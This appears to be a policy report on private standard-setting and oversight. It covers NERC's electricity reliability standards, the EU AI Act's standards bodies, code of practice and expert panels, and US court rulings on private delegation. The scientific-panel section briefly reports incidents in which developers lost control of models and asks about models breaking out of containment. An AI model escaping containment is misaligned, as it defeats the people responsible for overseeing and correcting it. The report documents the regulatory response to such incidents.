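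NERC's manual states that no single interest can defeat a proposal, but the voting rules only partly prevent this. If all ten segments have full weight and one is unanimously opposed, the other nine must average at least 74% in favour for the standard to pass. The required average rises to 83% with two segments opposed and 95% with three. With four opposed, the standard cannot pass.

A company can vote in every segment where it qualifies, which makes it easier to unite four segments. A large utility often owns power lines, serves households, generates electricity and trades it, so it has a vote in four segments. If those four segments were 30% in favour and the other six were 90% in favour, the overall result would be 66%, just short of two-thirds.

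The other segments also tend to have fewer voters and may not reach full weight. In one hypothetical ballot in NERC's *Weighted Segment Voting Examples* (2024), the four segments where large utilities typically vote hold 49% of the total weight. The scheme protects small groups from large ones, but protects them much less from one kind of company that belongs to several groups.

Three standards that went to NERC's trustees in June 2026 suggest how much a government deadline matters (NERC, *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting*, 2026).

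| Standard | FERC deadline | First ballot | Latest ballot reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting sudden losses of solar and similar generation | None | 32% (September 2023) | 91% (January 2026) |
| Physical security of substations | None | 12% (July 2024) | 79% (May 2026) |
| Monitoring of internal computer networks | September 2026 | 84% (January 2026) | 87% (March 2026) |

Three cases prove little, and the network standard was probably easier to agree on because it was a narrow extension of an existing one. But the substation standard was urgent too. In December 2022, FERC had asked NERC to review the old one because reports of attacks were rising. Voters rejected three drafts, and some objected to the cost of assessing their sites more often. The drafting team kept the three-year interval that those voters disliked but let companies justify which type of electrical fault they used in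 their studies.

### When a ballot fails

In 2010 FERC objected that NERC's voting rules could let companies veto standards that FERC had ordered. NERC responded with a special procedure for such standards, section 321 of its rules.

The trustees can send a failed standard back for another vote, with a public technical conference to work through the objections. If support then reaches 60%, they can adopt the standard without the usual two-thirds. As a last resort, they can have a new draft written and adopt it after public comment, without the industry's approval.

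The trustees first used section 321 in August 2024, for a standard on *inverters*, the electronics that connect solar panels, batteries and many wind turbines to the grid. Some inverters shut down during a brief disturbance, just when the grid needs their power. NERC had known about this since 2016, when a wildfire in California disturbed power lines and the grid suddenly lost about 1,200 megawatts (MW) of solar generation. FERC ordered standards in October 2023 with a first deadline of November 2024, but the ballots on the draft requiring inverters to stay connected failed. After the trustees intervened, NERC held the conference, revised the draft and met the deadline. FERC approved the standard on 24 July 2025, according to NYSRC's *NERC Reliability Standard Balloting Summary* (2026).

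Section 321 is valuable because the threat of using it gives companies a reason to improve a draft standard instead of voting it down, since they may get a standard anyway. But it applies only when FERC has ordered the standard, so it didn't help with frozen power plants, a problem that FERC left to NERC's judgement for years.

### Frozen power plants, 2011 to 2025

In early February 2011, extreme cold shut down power plants in Texas and neighbouring states. About 1.3 million customers had no electricity at the worst point, and 4.4 million lost it at some time over three days, according to NERC's *February 2011 Southwest Cold Weather Event*. That August, FERC and NERC's *Report on Outages and Curtailments During the Southwest Cold Weather Event* (2011) traced most of the failures to the weather. Pipes and sensors had frozen at plants that their owners had not prepared for the cold. Similar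 failures had occurred in Texas in 1989, and many owners had not followed the recommendations made afterwards.

NERC considered a binding standard on preparing plants for winter but settled for a voluntary guideline. A guideline is quicker to write and update, and it can allow for the different protection that plants need in Texas and Minnesota. But a plant owner pays the full cost of insulation and heaters, while everyone connected to the grid shares the benefit of its stability. Advice alone was unlikely to persuade owners to pay for this protection, and it had already failed once in Texas.

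In January 2018, cold weather caused failures or reduced output at 183 generating units across the south-central states. Grid operators narrowly avoided cutting off households. A joint staff report in July 2019 recommended a compulsory standard, and NERC began drafting one.

It was not finished by February 2021, when another severe freeze hit Texas. For more than two days, an average of 34,000 MW of generation was out of service in the main Texas grid, nearly half of that grid's record winter demand, according to FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021). Operators there and in neighbouring regions had to cut 23,418 MW of demand to protect the wider system, the largest deliberate blackout in American history. More than 200 people died in Texas. Frozen equipment was the leading cause of the plant failures, and most of the units that froze did so at temperatures their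 owners had said they could withstand.

NERC and FERC then moved much faster:

- In August 2021 FERC approved the first winter standards, which required owners to have a preparation plan for each plant. They took effect in April 2023, too late for a storm in December 2022 that forced utilities in Tennessee and the Carolinas to cut power.
- In February 2023 FERC approved a stronger standard that required plants to be able to run in the extreme cold expected at their location. Owners could escape some of the work by citing technical, commercial or operational constraints, and FERC ordered NERC to tighten this exception.
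- In February 2024 FERC approved two standards on emergency operations and planning, as Troutman Energy Report's *NERC News* recorded.
- In June 2024 FERC approved a revised version of the plant standard but found the exception still too vague. It gave NERC nine months to fix it.
- The industry failed to approve the next draft, and in early 2025 the trustees used section 321 again. FERC approved the result in September 2025.

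FERC approved each winter standard and ordered changes, so an imperfect rule could bind companies while NERC worked on a better one. This is a good way around the main weakness of approve-or-remand power, but it was slow. FERC had to ask twice for a clearer exception, and more than two and a half years passed between its first request and the final text. An agency that could amend the standard itself might have fixed the wording in 2023.

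Ten years passed between the 2011 report and FERC's first approval, and for nearly eight of them neither FERC nor NERC was pursuing a binding rule. Drafting took about two years after the 2019 report, and FERC reviewed each version of the main standards in roughly two to five months. FERC and NERC share the blame for the delay, because NERC chose the guideline and FERC could have ordered a standard at any time but did not.

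A standard in 2012 would probably have reduced the damage in 2021 but not prevented the blackout entirely. Shortages of natural gas were the second-largest cause of plant failures, and section 215 doesn't let NERC regulate gas wells or pipelines.

### Data centres in 2026

Data centres gave NERC a chance to show it had learned to work faster. When voltage dips, even for a fraction of a second, a data centre may protect its computers by switching to its own backup power. If many do so at once, the grid has more generation than demand, which can push voltage and frequency too high. In July 2024 about 60 data centres in northern Virginia disconnected together, and demand fell by roughly 1,500 MW. NERC's board papers record such events in the eastern and Texas grids since 2022. The utilities' planning studies had predicted none of them.

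NERC set up a task force on large electricity users in August 2024 but did not start work on a standard until March 2026, when its chief executive promised to move "at the speed of risk", according to Texas RE's *Large Load Accelerated Action Plan* (2026). In May, as a stopgap, NERC issued a rare alert at its highest level, urging utilities to take seven steps immediately. NERC (2026) noted that data centres were not yet registered with it, so it could address only the companies that supplied their power.

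On 16 July FERC ordered NERC to file standards by the end of the year and a plan for further standards by 1 March 2027. The order set no technical requirements of its own (Wilson, Li and Grostefon 2026, *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads*). NERC opened a 30-day comment period on the draft standards in August, and they passed their final ballot by mid-October. NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November (Patel 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

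Eight months from request to filing is remarkably quick for NERC. It filed the inverter standard eight years after the California wildfire and the first winter standards ten years after the 2011 outages. FERC's deadline explains some of the speed, although NERC had set itself the same deadline in March. NERC also appointed an advisory group that included experts from the kind of companies the standards would cover for the first time. This was important because utilities do not design data centres and may not know how the centres' protective equipment behaves.

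NERC also saved time by leaving the hardest requirement, that data centres stay connected through a voltage dip, for a later phase. The first standards cover how a data centre connects to the grid, what information it gives utilities, and how they communicate and coordinate protective equipment. The postponed requirement would address the Virginia problem directly, but inverter owners fought hardest over the equivalent rule, so the later phase will be a better test of whether the process has become faster.

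The drafts also became narrower. In April NERC proposed to cover sites using at least 20 MW and connected at 60 kilovolts or more. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reports that by October the thresholds were 50 MW and 100 kilovolts. Higher thresholds spare smaller sites the cost of compliance and let NERC concentrate on the largest ones. But the 60 data centres in Virginia dropped an average of only 25 MW each, so a group of sites below the new threshold could still disturb the grid.

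*Grid Reliability in the Electric Era* (Macey, Welton and Wiseman, 2024) argues that self-regulation was enough when regulated monopolies ran nearly every part of the electricity business, but that NERC is failing to adapt to a grid with more wind and solar power. The history of inverters and data centres supports part of this argument. In both cases, newer companies had much of the relevant knowledge, while utilities kept a large share of the votes. But NERC found the inverter problem itself, and its trustees overrode a failed industry ballot to deal with it.

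NERC is now changing how it develops standards. Henry's *Modernization of Standards Processes and Procedures Task Force* traces the effort partly to difficulties with the inverter and winter standards. Under draft rules that NERC plans to put to its trustees in spring 2027, drafting teams would focus on comments first and hold formal ballots near the end to confirm agreement. NERC would also abolish the Standards Committee and merge some segments, combining generators with electricity traders and large customers with small ones.

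If the other segments remain separate, the merger would reduce the number of segments from ten to eight, and large utilities would typically vote in three of them instead of four. If those three segments voted the same way with full weight, they would hold 37.5% of the vote, still enough to block a standard that everyone else supported.

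## The EU AI Act: standards bodies, an advisory forum and a scientific panel

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, several kinds of outside adviser. Private standards bodies draft technical requirements, an advisory forum represents interested groups, and a scientific panel advises on the most capable models. The Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models through its AI Office, and national authorities supervise most other systems.

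The standards mainly concern *high-risk* systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps run critical infrastructure. The act requires risk management, representative data and human oversight, but it doesn't specify how much risk or bias is acceptable. *Making digital regulation work* (2025) explains that legislators deliberately kept these requirements abstract and relied on technical standards to make them specific.

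### Article 40 and the presumption of compliance

A *harmonised standard* is a European standard that a private body writes at the Commission's request. For AI, the Commission sent its request to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations made up of national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR. They gave the work to JTC 21, a joint committee they had created in June 2021. Experts draft the text in working groups. The national bodies then open it to public comment and vote on it, and the Commission checks the result against the law.

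If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the *Official Journal*, the EU's legal gazette. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, an annex will match each legal requirement to the clauses that cover it. Under *Article 40* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), once the reference is published, a system that follows the standard is presumed to comply with those requirements. The article also allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models.

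Companies may comply without following the standards, but they would have to show that their own methods are good enough. Makers of some biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may assess their own products if they follow the standards in full. Otherwise they need an outside inspector.

The European Commission's position resembles that of FERC, the American electricity regulator. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it may check whether a standard satisfies the law but may not interfere with the technical content. Unlike FERC, the Commission can write its own requirements, called *common specifications*, if the standards are late or inadequate (Article 41).

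The Commission also follows the drafting closely. By late 2025, seven officials had registered with JTC 21 as non-voting observers, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the act. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems with scope and the level of technical detail. The Commission used outside consultants to assess earlier standards on other products, but has decided to use its own staff to assess the AI standards.

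### Three years to the first standard

The original deadlines come from a timeline by the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments. The later dates in the table show how far the work slipped.

| Date | What happened or was due |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards, with a deadline of April 2025 |
| Mid-2025 | The Commission replaces the request and moves the deadline to August 2026 |
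| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt emergency measures to speed up the work |
| July 2026 | They adopt their first standard written for the act's high-risk duties |
| August 2026 | Original start date for most high-risk duties |
| December 2027 | New start date for high-risk uses such as recruitment |
| August 2028 | New start date for AI in regulated products such as toys |

The July standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, the procedures a company uses to keep its products within the law. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN/CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* describes the standard as in force since 14 October, but companies that follow it gain a presumption of compliance only if the Commission cites it in the *Official Journal*. In 2026 Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's standards website, listed 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 still in development.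 JTC 21's standards on risk management and trustworthiness were still drafts, but it had finished one on the competence of professional AI ethicists.

Adam Leon Smith, a specialist in AI standards, attributes the delay to the complexity of the subject, the standards bodies' limited resources and the need for agreement within a large and varied committee. One dispute held up the quality management standard for more than a year. American technology companies wanted to reuse ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. A Microsoft employee who had edited that standard was also JTC 21's editor for the European one.

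Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, objected that the international standard dealt with an organisation and its processes, whereas the AI Act regulates products. The Commission also found the standard unsuitable, because it addressed risks to the organisation, while the act is concerned with risks to people's health, safety and rights. JTC 21 eventually went through the international text line by line and departed from it where necessary. The dispute delayed the work by a year, but the regulator had enough expertise to recognise that a respected standard did not suit the act's purpose.

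To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to publish key standards without the usual final vote if the national bodies supported them at the public comment stage. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls the measure exceptional and temporary. JTC 21 will deal with any comments in the next version of the standard, so companies may have to build systems around a version with known problems.

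In November 2025 the Commission cited the missing standards when it proposed to postpone the high-risk duties. The duties would have started some months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, and by fixed dates at the latest. The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), set only fixed dates. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the postponed duty to assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights will apply from 2 December 2027.

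Fixed dates are the better choice. If the duties began only when the standards were ready, a company could delay them by slowing down a committee on which it sat. Still, companies gained at least 16 months because a private committee missed its deadlines. Article 41 let the Commission write the requirements itself, but in late 2025 the Commission said it had no plans to do so and might issue guidance instead.

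### Who sits on JTC 21

The main public count comes from Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025). Corporate Europe Observatory is a campaign group that tracks business lobbying. It searched LinkedIn for people who said they were involved in JTC 21, then added others whom colleagues or conference organisers had described as members. It found 143 people:

- 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55% of the total;
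- 23 came from universities and think tanks (16%);
- 13 came from civil society (9%).

Nearly a quarter of the company representatives worked for American firms. Microsoft and IBM had four current employees each.

The count is incomplete, since the Commission put the membership at more than 200. Corporate Europe Observatory acknowledges that it could not confirm every name, but sees no reason to expect a bias in who advertises their membership. That seems optimistic, because consultants win clients by displaying their expertise and so are probably more likely than civil servants to mention the committee on LinkedIn.

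JTC 21 has its own figures, from a questionnaire that its task group on inclusiveness sent to members in March 2025. The Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Two months earlier, in the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), officials had acknowledged that industry was still in the majority and called this a functional feature of highly technical standards. The two counts may differ partly because a self-employed consultant could be counted as an "independent" in one and as a consultant in the other.

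Neither count measures influence very well. An officer on one national committee estimated that about 20 people followed the work and at most five wrote the standards. The national bodies also hold the votes, and industry is well represented in them. On France's AI committee, companies had more than half the seats and civil society had 4%.

A large technology company can join the national standards body in every European country where it has a branch, an advantage similar to that of a large American utility that can vote in several of NERC's segments. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had raised their hands together, expressed very similar views, and turned out to have the same manager. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. A delegation's leader has to present the position agreed by the national committee, but can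 influence the committee before it decides.

### The cost of taking part

A consumer group or charity that wants to join must usually pay a membership fee to a national standards body and cover its expert's travel. It also needs someone who can follow the work for years. One non-profit's expert said it took nine months to get access to the documents. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) described attending meetings and gathering her members' feedback as a full-time job.

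EU law tries to help small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment by giving four organisations a right to take part in standard-setting on their behalf, but not to vote on the standards. On average, the Commission gives the consumer body €1.37 million a year, the environmental body €833,000 and the workers' body, ETUC, €366,000. The small-business body has received €1.65 million. These sums pay for work on every kind of product, from toys to machinery, as well as AI. According to the Commission, the grants cover most of the organisations' costs. But they do not pay for the additional experts that a large company can send.

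The four organisations have some influence. The small-business body chairs the working group that drafts the standards on risk management and quality management. ETUC leads the inclusiveness group, which reviews ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), meant to help more people take part.

Money would not settle whether standards bodies should decide these questions, because some are political, such as how differently a recruitment program may treat men and women. The legal scholars Karen Yeung and Shaw argue in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* that the Commission should preside over politically contested digital standards, using common specifications. The Commission, a public authority, would then make the choice, but it would still need outside help to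 measure differences in treatment.

### A faster route: the Code of Practice

The act's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, long before any harmonised standard for them could be ready. The act therefore called for a *code of practice*, a voluntary document that developers can use to show they comply. The AI Office appointed independent chairs and vice-chairs to write it. Most were academics, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The group also included Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

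The Commission received 430 submissions, and almost 1,000 organisations and individuals asked to take part. Work began in September 2024. The chairs published three drafts for comment, starting that November, and the final code on 10 July 2025. The code was about ten weeks late but took less than ten months to produce, while JTC 21 needed more than three years to produce its first standard for the high-risk duties.

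The difference came largely from who could change the text. Developers, civil society groups and academics could comment, but only the chairs could revise the draft, and no participant could vote it down. The Commission and the member states then assessed and endorsed the finished code. The chairs also had an easier job in some respects, because the code covers few companies and can describe good practice more loosely than a product standard can.

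Industry complained that the code went too far. Meta refused to sign it, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and demanded more than the act did. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Most other leading Western developers signed the whole code.

Civil society groups complained about access because developers had workshops with the chairs that other participants could not attend. Corporate Europe Observatory considered the process at least as friendly to industry as JTC 21. Rights groups later objected that the drafters had made it largely optional for developers to assess risks such as discrimination. The workshops were defensible as a way to learn how developers test their models, but the chairs could have published a full record of what the developers asked for.

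The code carries less legal weight than a harmonised standard, because signing it does not create the same presumption of compliance. It also depends heavily on what developers report about themselves. Uuk describes an open letter in which three campaign groups and several researchers urged the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, such as those about computing use and test results.

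### The advisory forum

Article 67 creates a forum to advise the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states. According to the European Commission's *AI Advisory Forum*, officials chose 174 members from more than 700 applicants in industry, universities and civil society. Five organisations have permanent seats: the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and for cybersecurity, and the standards bodies CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, which specialises in telecommunications.

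The permanent seats let the forum question the people responsible for the standards. They also create a conflict of interest, because the Commission must consult the forum when it drafts common specifications, and CEN and CENELEC would therefore help advise on rules meant to replace their own late or inadequate standards.

The Commission appointed the advisory forum's members on 1 June 2026, almost two years after the act entered into force. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law complained in *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* that this was nine months after applications closed, and that the forum had missed important work on guidelines in the first half of 2026. Under Article 40, the Commission must consult the forum when preparing a standards request, but it made both of its requests before the forum had any members.

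The forum first met on 19 June. At its second meeting, on 16 November, members adopted rules of procedure and elected two co-chairs, one for commercial and one for non-commercial interests. They also discussed AI companions and AI agents as possible subjects for advice, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* (2026). The forum gives opinions at the request of the Commission or the board, so officials have considerable control over what it examines.

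### The scientific panel and its alerts

The panel under Article 68 is smaller and more specialised. Its 60 experts must be independent of AI developers and serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity. No country may have more than three, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* adds that at least 80% must come from the EU and closely associated European countries. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an Irish researcher on AI risk, chairs the panel. The members include Bengio and Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI.

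The panel's most unusual power is the *qualified alert*, a formal warning to the AI Office that gives the panel's reasons. The panel can send one if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that a model is capable enough to fall under the act's stricter rules. The AI Office may respond by demanding documents or testing the model, but it doesn't have to act. The panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information from a developer if the panel needs it for its work.

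In June 2025 the Commission advertised for experts to join the scientific panel. It appointed them a year later, two months before it gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models. Its members then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic, as described in the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office asked about every instance in which a model had broken out of containment, including whether it had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result.

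At its meeting on 23 November, the panel planned work on testing methods, cyberattacks, manipulation, weapons risks and loss of control. The Commission's account of the meeting mentions no formal alert. An alert may matter most as a threat, since officials would find it hard to explain after an accident why they had ignored a reasoned warning from 60 named scientists.

### Secrecy and the courts

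The Commission publishes the panel members' biographies and declarations of interest on its *AI Scientific Panel* page. Outsiders know far less about JTC 21. Its code of conduct stops participants from revealing one another's identity or employer without consent when they use information from outside the official minutes. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it could see only which national body had appointed each expert, so it has to judge their technical advice without a list of who employs them. Medicare's officials at least know which specialty is asking for a higher fee.

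Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman, who opened an inquiry in September 2025. The complaint relied on two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice.

In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a builder had used crushed rock under a youth centre in Dublin. The rock contained pyrite, which swelled and damaged the building. The dispute with the supplier depended partly on a harmonised standard, and Ireland's Supreme Court asked whether the EU court could interpret a text that a private body had written. The EU court held that it could, because the standard formed part of EU law. The Commission had requested the standard, supervised the work and published a reference to it, and following it had legal effects. The judges also expected the Commission to subject the work to "detailed monitoring". The Commission has since tightened its requests and checks, which makes a poor standard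 less likely to pass but gives the drafters more requirements to meet.

In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused because the standards bodies sold them under copyright. The Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosure, since people must be able to read the law. The ruling goes further than HIPAA, which does not require free access to compulsory standards.

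The Commission argues that neither ruling creates a right to see JTC 21's earlier drafts, minutes or experts' contributions, because a standard becomes part of EU law only when its reference appears in the *Official Journal*. It adds that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. People can comment on a draft during the public consultation and obtain the final standard, but they may never learn which company proposed a particular clause. The commercial argument is reasonable for drafts that the standards bodies hope to sell. It is much weaker for a list of the experts' employers, which has no obvious sales value and would help officials and the public allow for those employers' interests.

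## Universal service and horse racing: the constitutional limit on private power

Like the EU's Court of Justice, American courts look at how closely a public authority supervises private rule-makers. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, the agency has to stay in charge. Judges disagree about how much control the agency must have, and about whether it can wait to step in until the private body has acted against someone.

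The doctrine comes from two Supreme Court cases about coal. A 1935 law let the largest producers and a majority of miners agree on maximum working hours, which then bound every other mine in the country. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936) the Court struck this down because it gave some companies power over competitors with opposing interests. Congress then passed a law under which boards of producers proposed minimum prices to a federal commission, which could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld that law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940).

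The producers had as much to gain in 1940 as in 1936, but in 1940 a public body made the decision. The doctrine therefore offers little protection against capture. A biased adviser can pass the test as long as an official has the power to reject its advice.

### The universal service fee

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, runs a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Telecoms carriers pay for it. Each owes a percentage of its revenue, the *contribution factor*, which changes every quarter, as Weil's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Universal Service Fund Against Nondelegation Challenge* (2025) explains. A private non-profit, the Universal Service Administrative Company, makes the forecasts behind the percentage. In simplified form:

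contribution factor = projected cost of the programmes ÷ carriers' projected revenue

If the programmes will cost $2 billion and the carriers will earn $6 billion, the factor is 33%, and a carrier with revenue of $30 million pays $10 million. Overestimating the costs by 5% would take another $100 million from the carriers.

Consumers' Research, a conservative advocacy group, argued that Congress had given away its power to the FCC and that the FCC had given it away again to the company. The Supreme Court rejected both claims in June 2025, by six votes to three. According to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research*, it held that the FCC relied on the company "only for non-binding advice". Judge Duncan (2026), in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, a later appeals decision on horse racing, lists the main reasons in Justice Elena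 Kagan's majority opinion:

- The FCC appoints the company's board and approves its budget.
- The company makes no policy and is "just doing arithmetic".
- It must follow the FCC's directions.
- The FCC can review the company's work afresh, and can revise a projection before it takes effect.

The last point could be challenged, because under the FCC's rules the figures take effect unless the agency acts within 14 days. The majority was satisfied because the FCC had a chance to correct them. By that reasoning, an agency could adopt nearly everything its adviser recommends, as Medicare long did with its fee committee, without breaking the rule.

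In his dissent, Justice Neil Gorsuch argued mainly that Congress had given the FCC a power to tax without setting a rate or a ceiling. That objection would apply even if the FCC's own staff did the calculations. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, who joined the majority, doubted that the private nondelegation doctrine exists as a separate rule.

### Who writes the rules for horse racing

In 2020, after doping scandals and years of calls for uniform rules, Congress recognised the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private non-profit that had incorporated in Delaware shortly before. The Authority writes and enforces national rules on drugs and racetrack safety for thoroughbred racing. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, supervises it.

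At first this supervision was limited. The FTC had 60 days to act on a proposed rule and had to approve it if it was consistent with the law. When people objected to a rule on horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the Authority's policy. In November 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck the law down because the FTC had too little control over the Authority.

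Congress responded within weeks. It borrowed wording from the securities law that governs FINRA and let the FTC "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules. All three appeals courts that have considered the amendment agree that it fixed the problem, according to *Off to the Races* (2026), an account of the litigation by the law firm FBT Gibbons.

Opponents still reasonably objected that a bad rule might bind people before the FTC could change it. Duncan answered that the FTC could postpone a rule's starting date. Texas also objected that the FTC, unlike the FCC, neither appoints the private body's board nor approves its budget. Duncan conceded the difference but thought the FTC's final say over the rules mattered far more.

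### Who enforces them

The Authority can also investigate people, demand records, search stables, impose fines and sue. A private contractor does most of the anti-doping work. By June 2026 the Authority's website listed 3,307 enforcement rulings. Someone it punishes can appeal to an administrative law judge (a government hearing officer) and then to the FTC, but the penalty applies during the appeal unless the judge or the FTC suspends it.

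In one case, investigators searched a vet's trailer and found two buckets of a substance that the Authority had banned two weeks earlier. The Authority accepted that the vet had bought it long before the ban and had forgotten it was there. It still imposed a $5,000 fine and a 14-month ban from practice. The judge upheld the penalty, and the FTC declined to review it.

The appeals courts have disagreed about these powers since 2024.

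| Date | Court | Decision on enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Sixth Circuit | Upholds the Authority's powers |
| July 2024 | Fifth Circuit | Strikes them down |
| September 2024 | Eighth Circuit | Upholds them, with one judge dissenting |
| October 2024 | Supreme Court | Suspends the Fifth Circuit's ruling |
| June 2025 | Supreme Court | Tells all three courts to reconsider in light of *Consumers' Research* |
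| December 2025 | Sixth Circuit | Upholds the powers again |
| June 2026 | Fifth Circuit | Strikes them down again, then suspends its own ruling |

Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton wrote both Sixth Circuit opinions. He relied on the FTC's fresh review of penalties and on its new power over the rules. The FTC could, for example, forbid overbroad demands for records or require the Authority to ask permission before it sues. The Authority therefore "lacks the final say over rulemaking and enforcement" (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional*, 2025).

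Duncan replied that Congress had plainly given the Authority these powers, and that an agency can't rewrite a statute by rule. He compared the scheme to a town where car enthusiasts with radar guns stop drivers and hand out speeding tickets, which the police review later. Anyone would say the enthusiasts were enforcing the law. If a driver settles, the police may never review the ticket. The FTC has no role, even afterwards, when the Authority asks a court for an injunction.

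Duncan has the better argument on searches and lawsuits, because a later review can cancel a fine but can't undo a search. Sutton's approach has the advantage of letting a court wait to see what limits the FTC imposes and judge the scheme as it operates, instead of striking it down for everyone.

Oklahoma, West Virginia and Louisiana lost in the Sixth Circuit and asked the Supreme Court in May 2026 to hear their case (Supreme Court docket, *Oklahoma, et al., Petitioners v. United States, et al*, 2026). FBT Gibbons reported in July that the Authority planned to appeal against the Fifth Circuit's ruling and that the Eighth Circuit had yet to rule again. *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026), the federal government's August response to the states, described the Authority as a private body that proposes rules and assists the FTC.

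The Authority also lost a lawsuit over its fees. It had charged racetracks partly according to their prize money, and Churchill Downs, which hosts the Kentucky Derby, sued over a bill of about $2 million. In April 2026 a federal court in Kentucky found the formula arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. The Authority now charges for each horse that starts a race.

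### Alpine Securities v. FINRA

The SEC supervises FINRA much more closely than the FTC supervises the racing authority. The SEC can enforce FINRA's rules itself, remove its directors for cause or withdraw its recognition, and the FTC has none of these powers over the authority. Even so, a court found a gap in the SEC's supervision.

FINRA accused Alpine Securities, a small brokerage in Utah, of breaking a FINRA order to stop certain practices, and began a fast-track case to expel it. Alpine sued. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that FINRA probably could not expel the firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because a firm that had already closed would gain little from winning an appeal months later.

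The court allowed FINRA to continue with its hearing and did not decide whether FINRA's officials need a government appointment. Judge Justin Walker would have stopped the case altogether. The ruling was preliminary, but a law can easily address the court's concern by delaying the most serious penalties until the agency has reviewed them.

### Which tasks a private body can safely have

| Task | What the agency should keep | Legal risk |
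|---|---|---|
| Advising, forecasting or measuring | The decision itself | Low since *Consumers' Research* |
| Drafting binding rules | Power to reject a rule on policy grounds, and preferably to change it | Low if the agency can do both |
| Fining | A fresh review, with power to suspend the fine | Courts disagree on whether later review is enough |
| Expelling a firm from its industry | Review before the expulsion takes effect | High without that review |
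| Investigating, searching and suing | Power to approve or stop each step | High without that power in the Fifth Circuit, lower in the Sixth |

It is less certain that an agency must be able to modify a private body's rules. The usual test refers to discretion to "approve, disapprove, or modify" them, and the "or" suggests that the power to refuse may be enough. The first racing law failed because the FTC could neither reject nor modify rules on policy grounds. The electricity regulator can't rewrite a grid standard, but it can reject one that is against the public interest, so its arrangement is probably constitutional. A new law would still be safer if it included a power to modify, since three appeals courts have now approved that wording.

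### The objection to a FINRA for AI

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are among those who favour a body like FINRA for frontier AI. The Washington Legal Foundation, which once sought the American Bar Association committee's records, thinks even FINRA goes too far. In *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, Morgan (2026) objects that "FINRA itself is unconstitutional".

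Morgan, a lawyer at the foundation, relies on the Constitution's Appointments Clause. It requires the President to appoint senior federal officers with the Senate's consent. Congress may let the President alone, the courts or heads of departments appoint junior ones. FINRA's officials enforce federal law but were not appointed in any of these ways. An AI regulator on the same model would have the same defect.

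Others have made this argument about horse racing. In a court brief, *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, the Reason Foundation argues that anyone who holds a continuing post with "significant authority" under federal law is an officer, even if the employer is nominally private. Berry (2026) took the same position for the Cato Institute in December in *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause*.

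In the opinion that struck down the racing authority's enforcement powers, the Fifth Circuit rejected the argument that the authority's directors are federal officers. Judge Duncan applied the test from a 1995 Supreme Court case about Amtrak, the passenger railway. Under that test, a corporation is part of the government if the government created it by special law, for public purposes, and keeps permanent power to appoint most of its directors. Private founders set up the racing authority and its board chooses its own members, so its directors are not federal officers. Duncan read the "significant authority" test as applying only to people who already worked in government.

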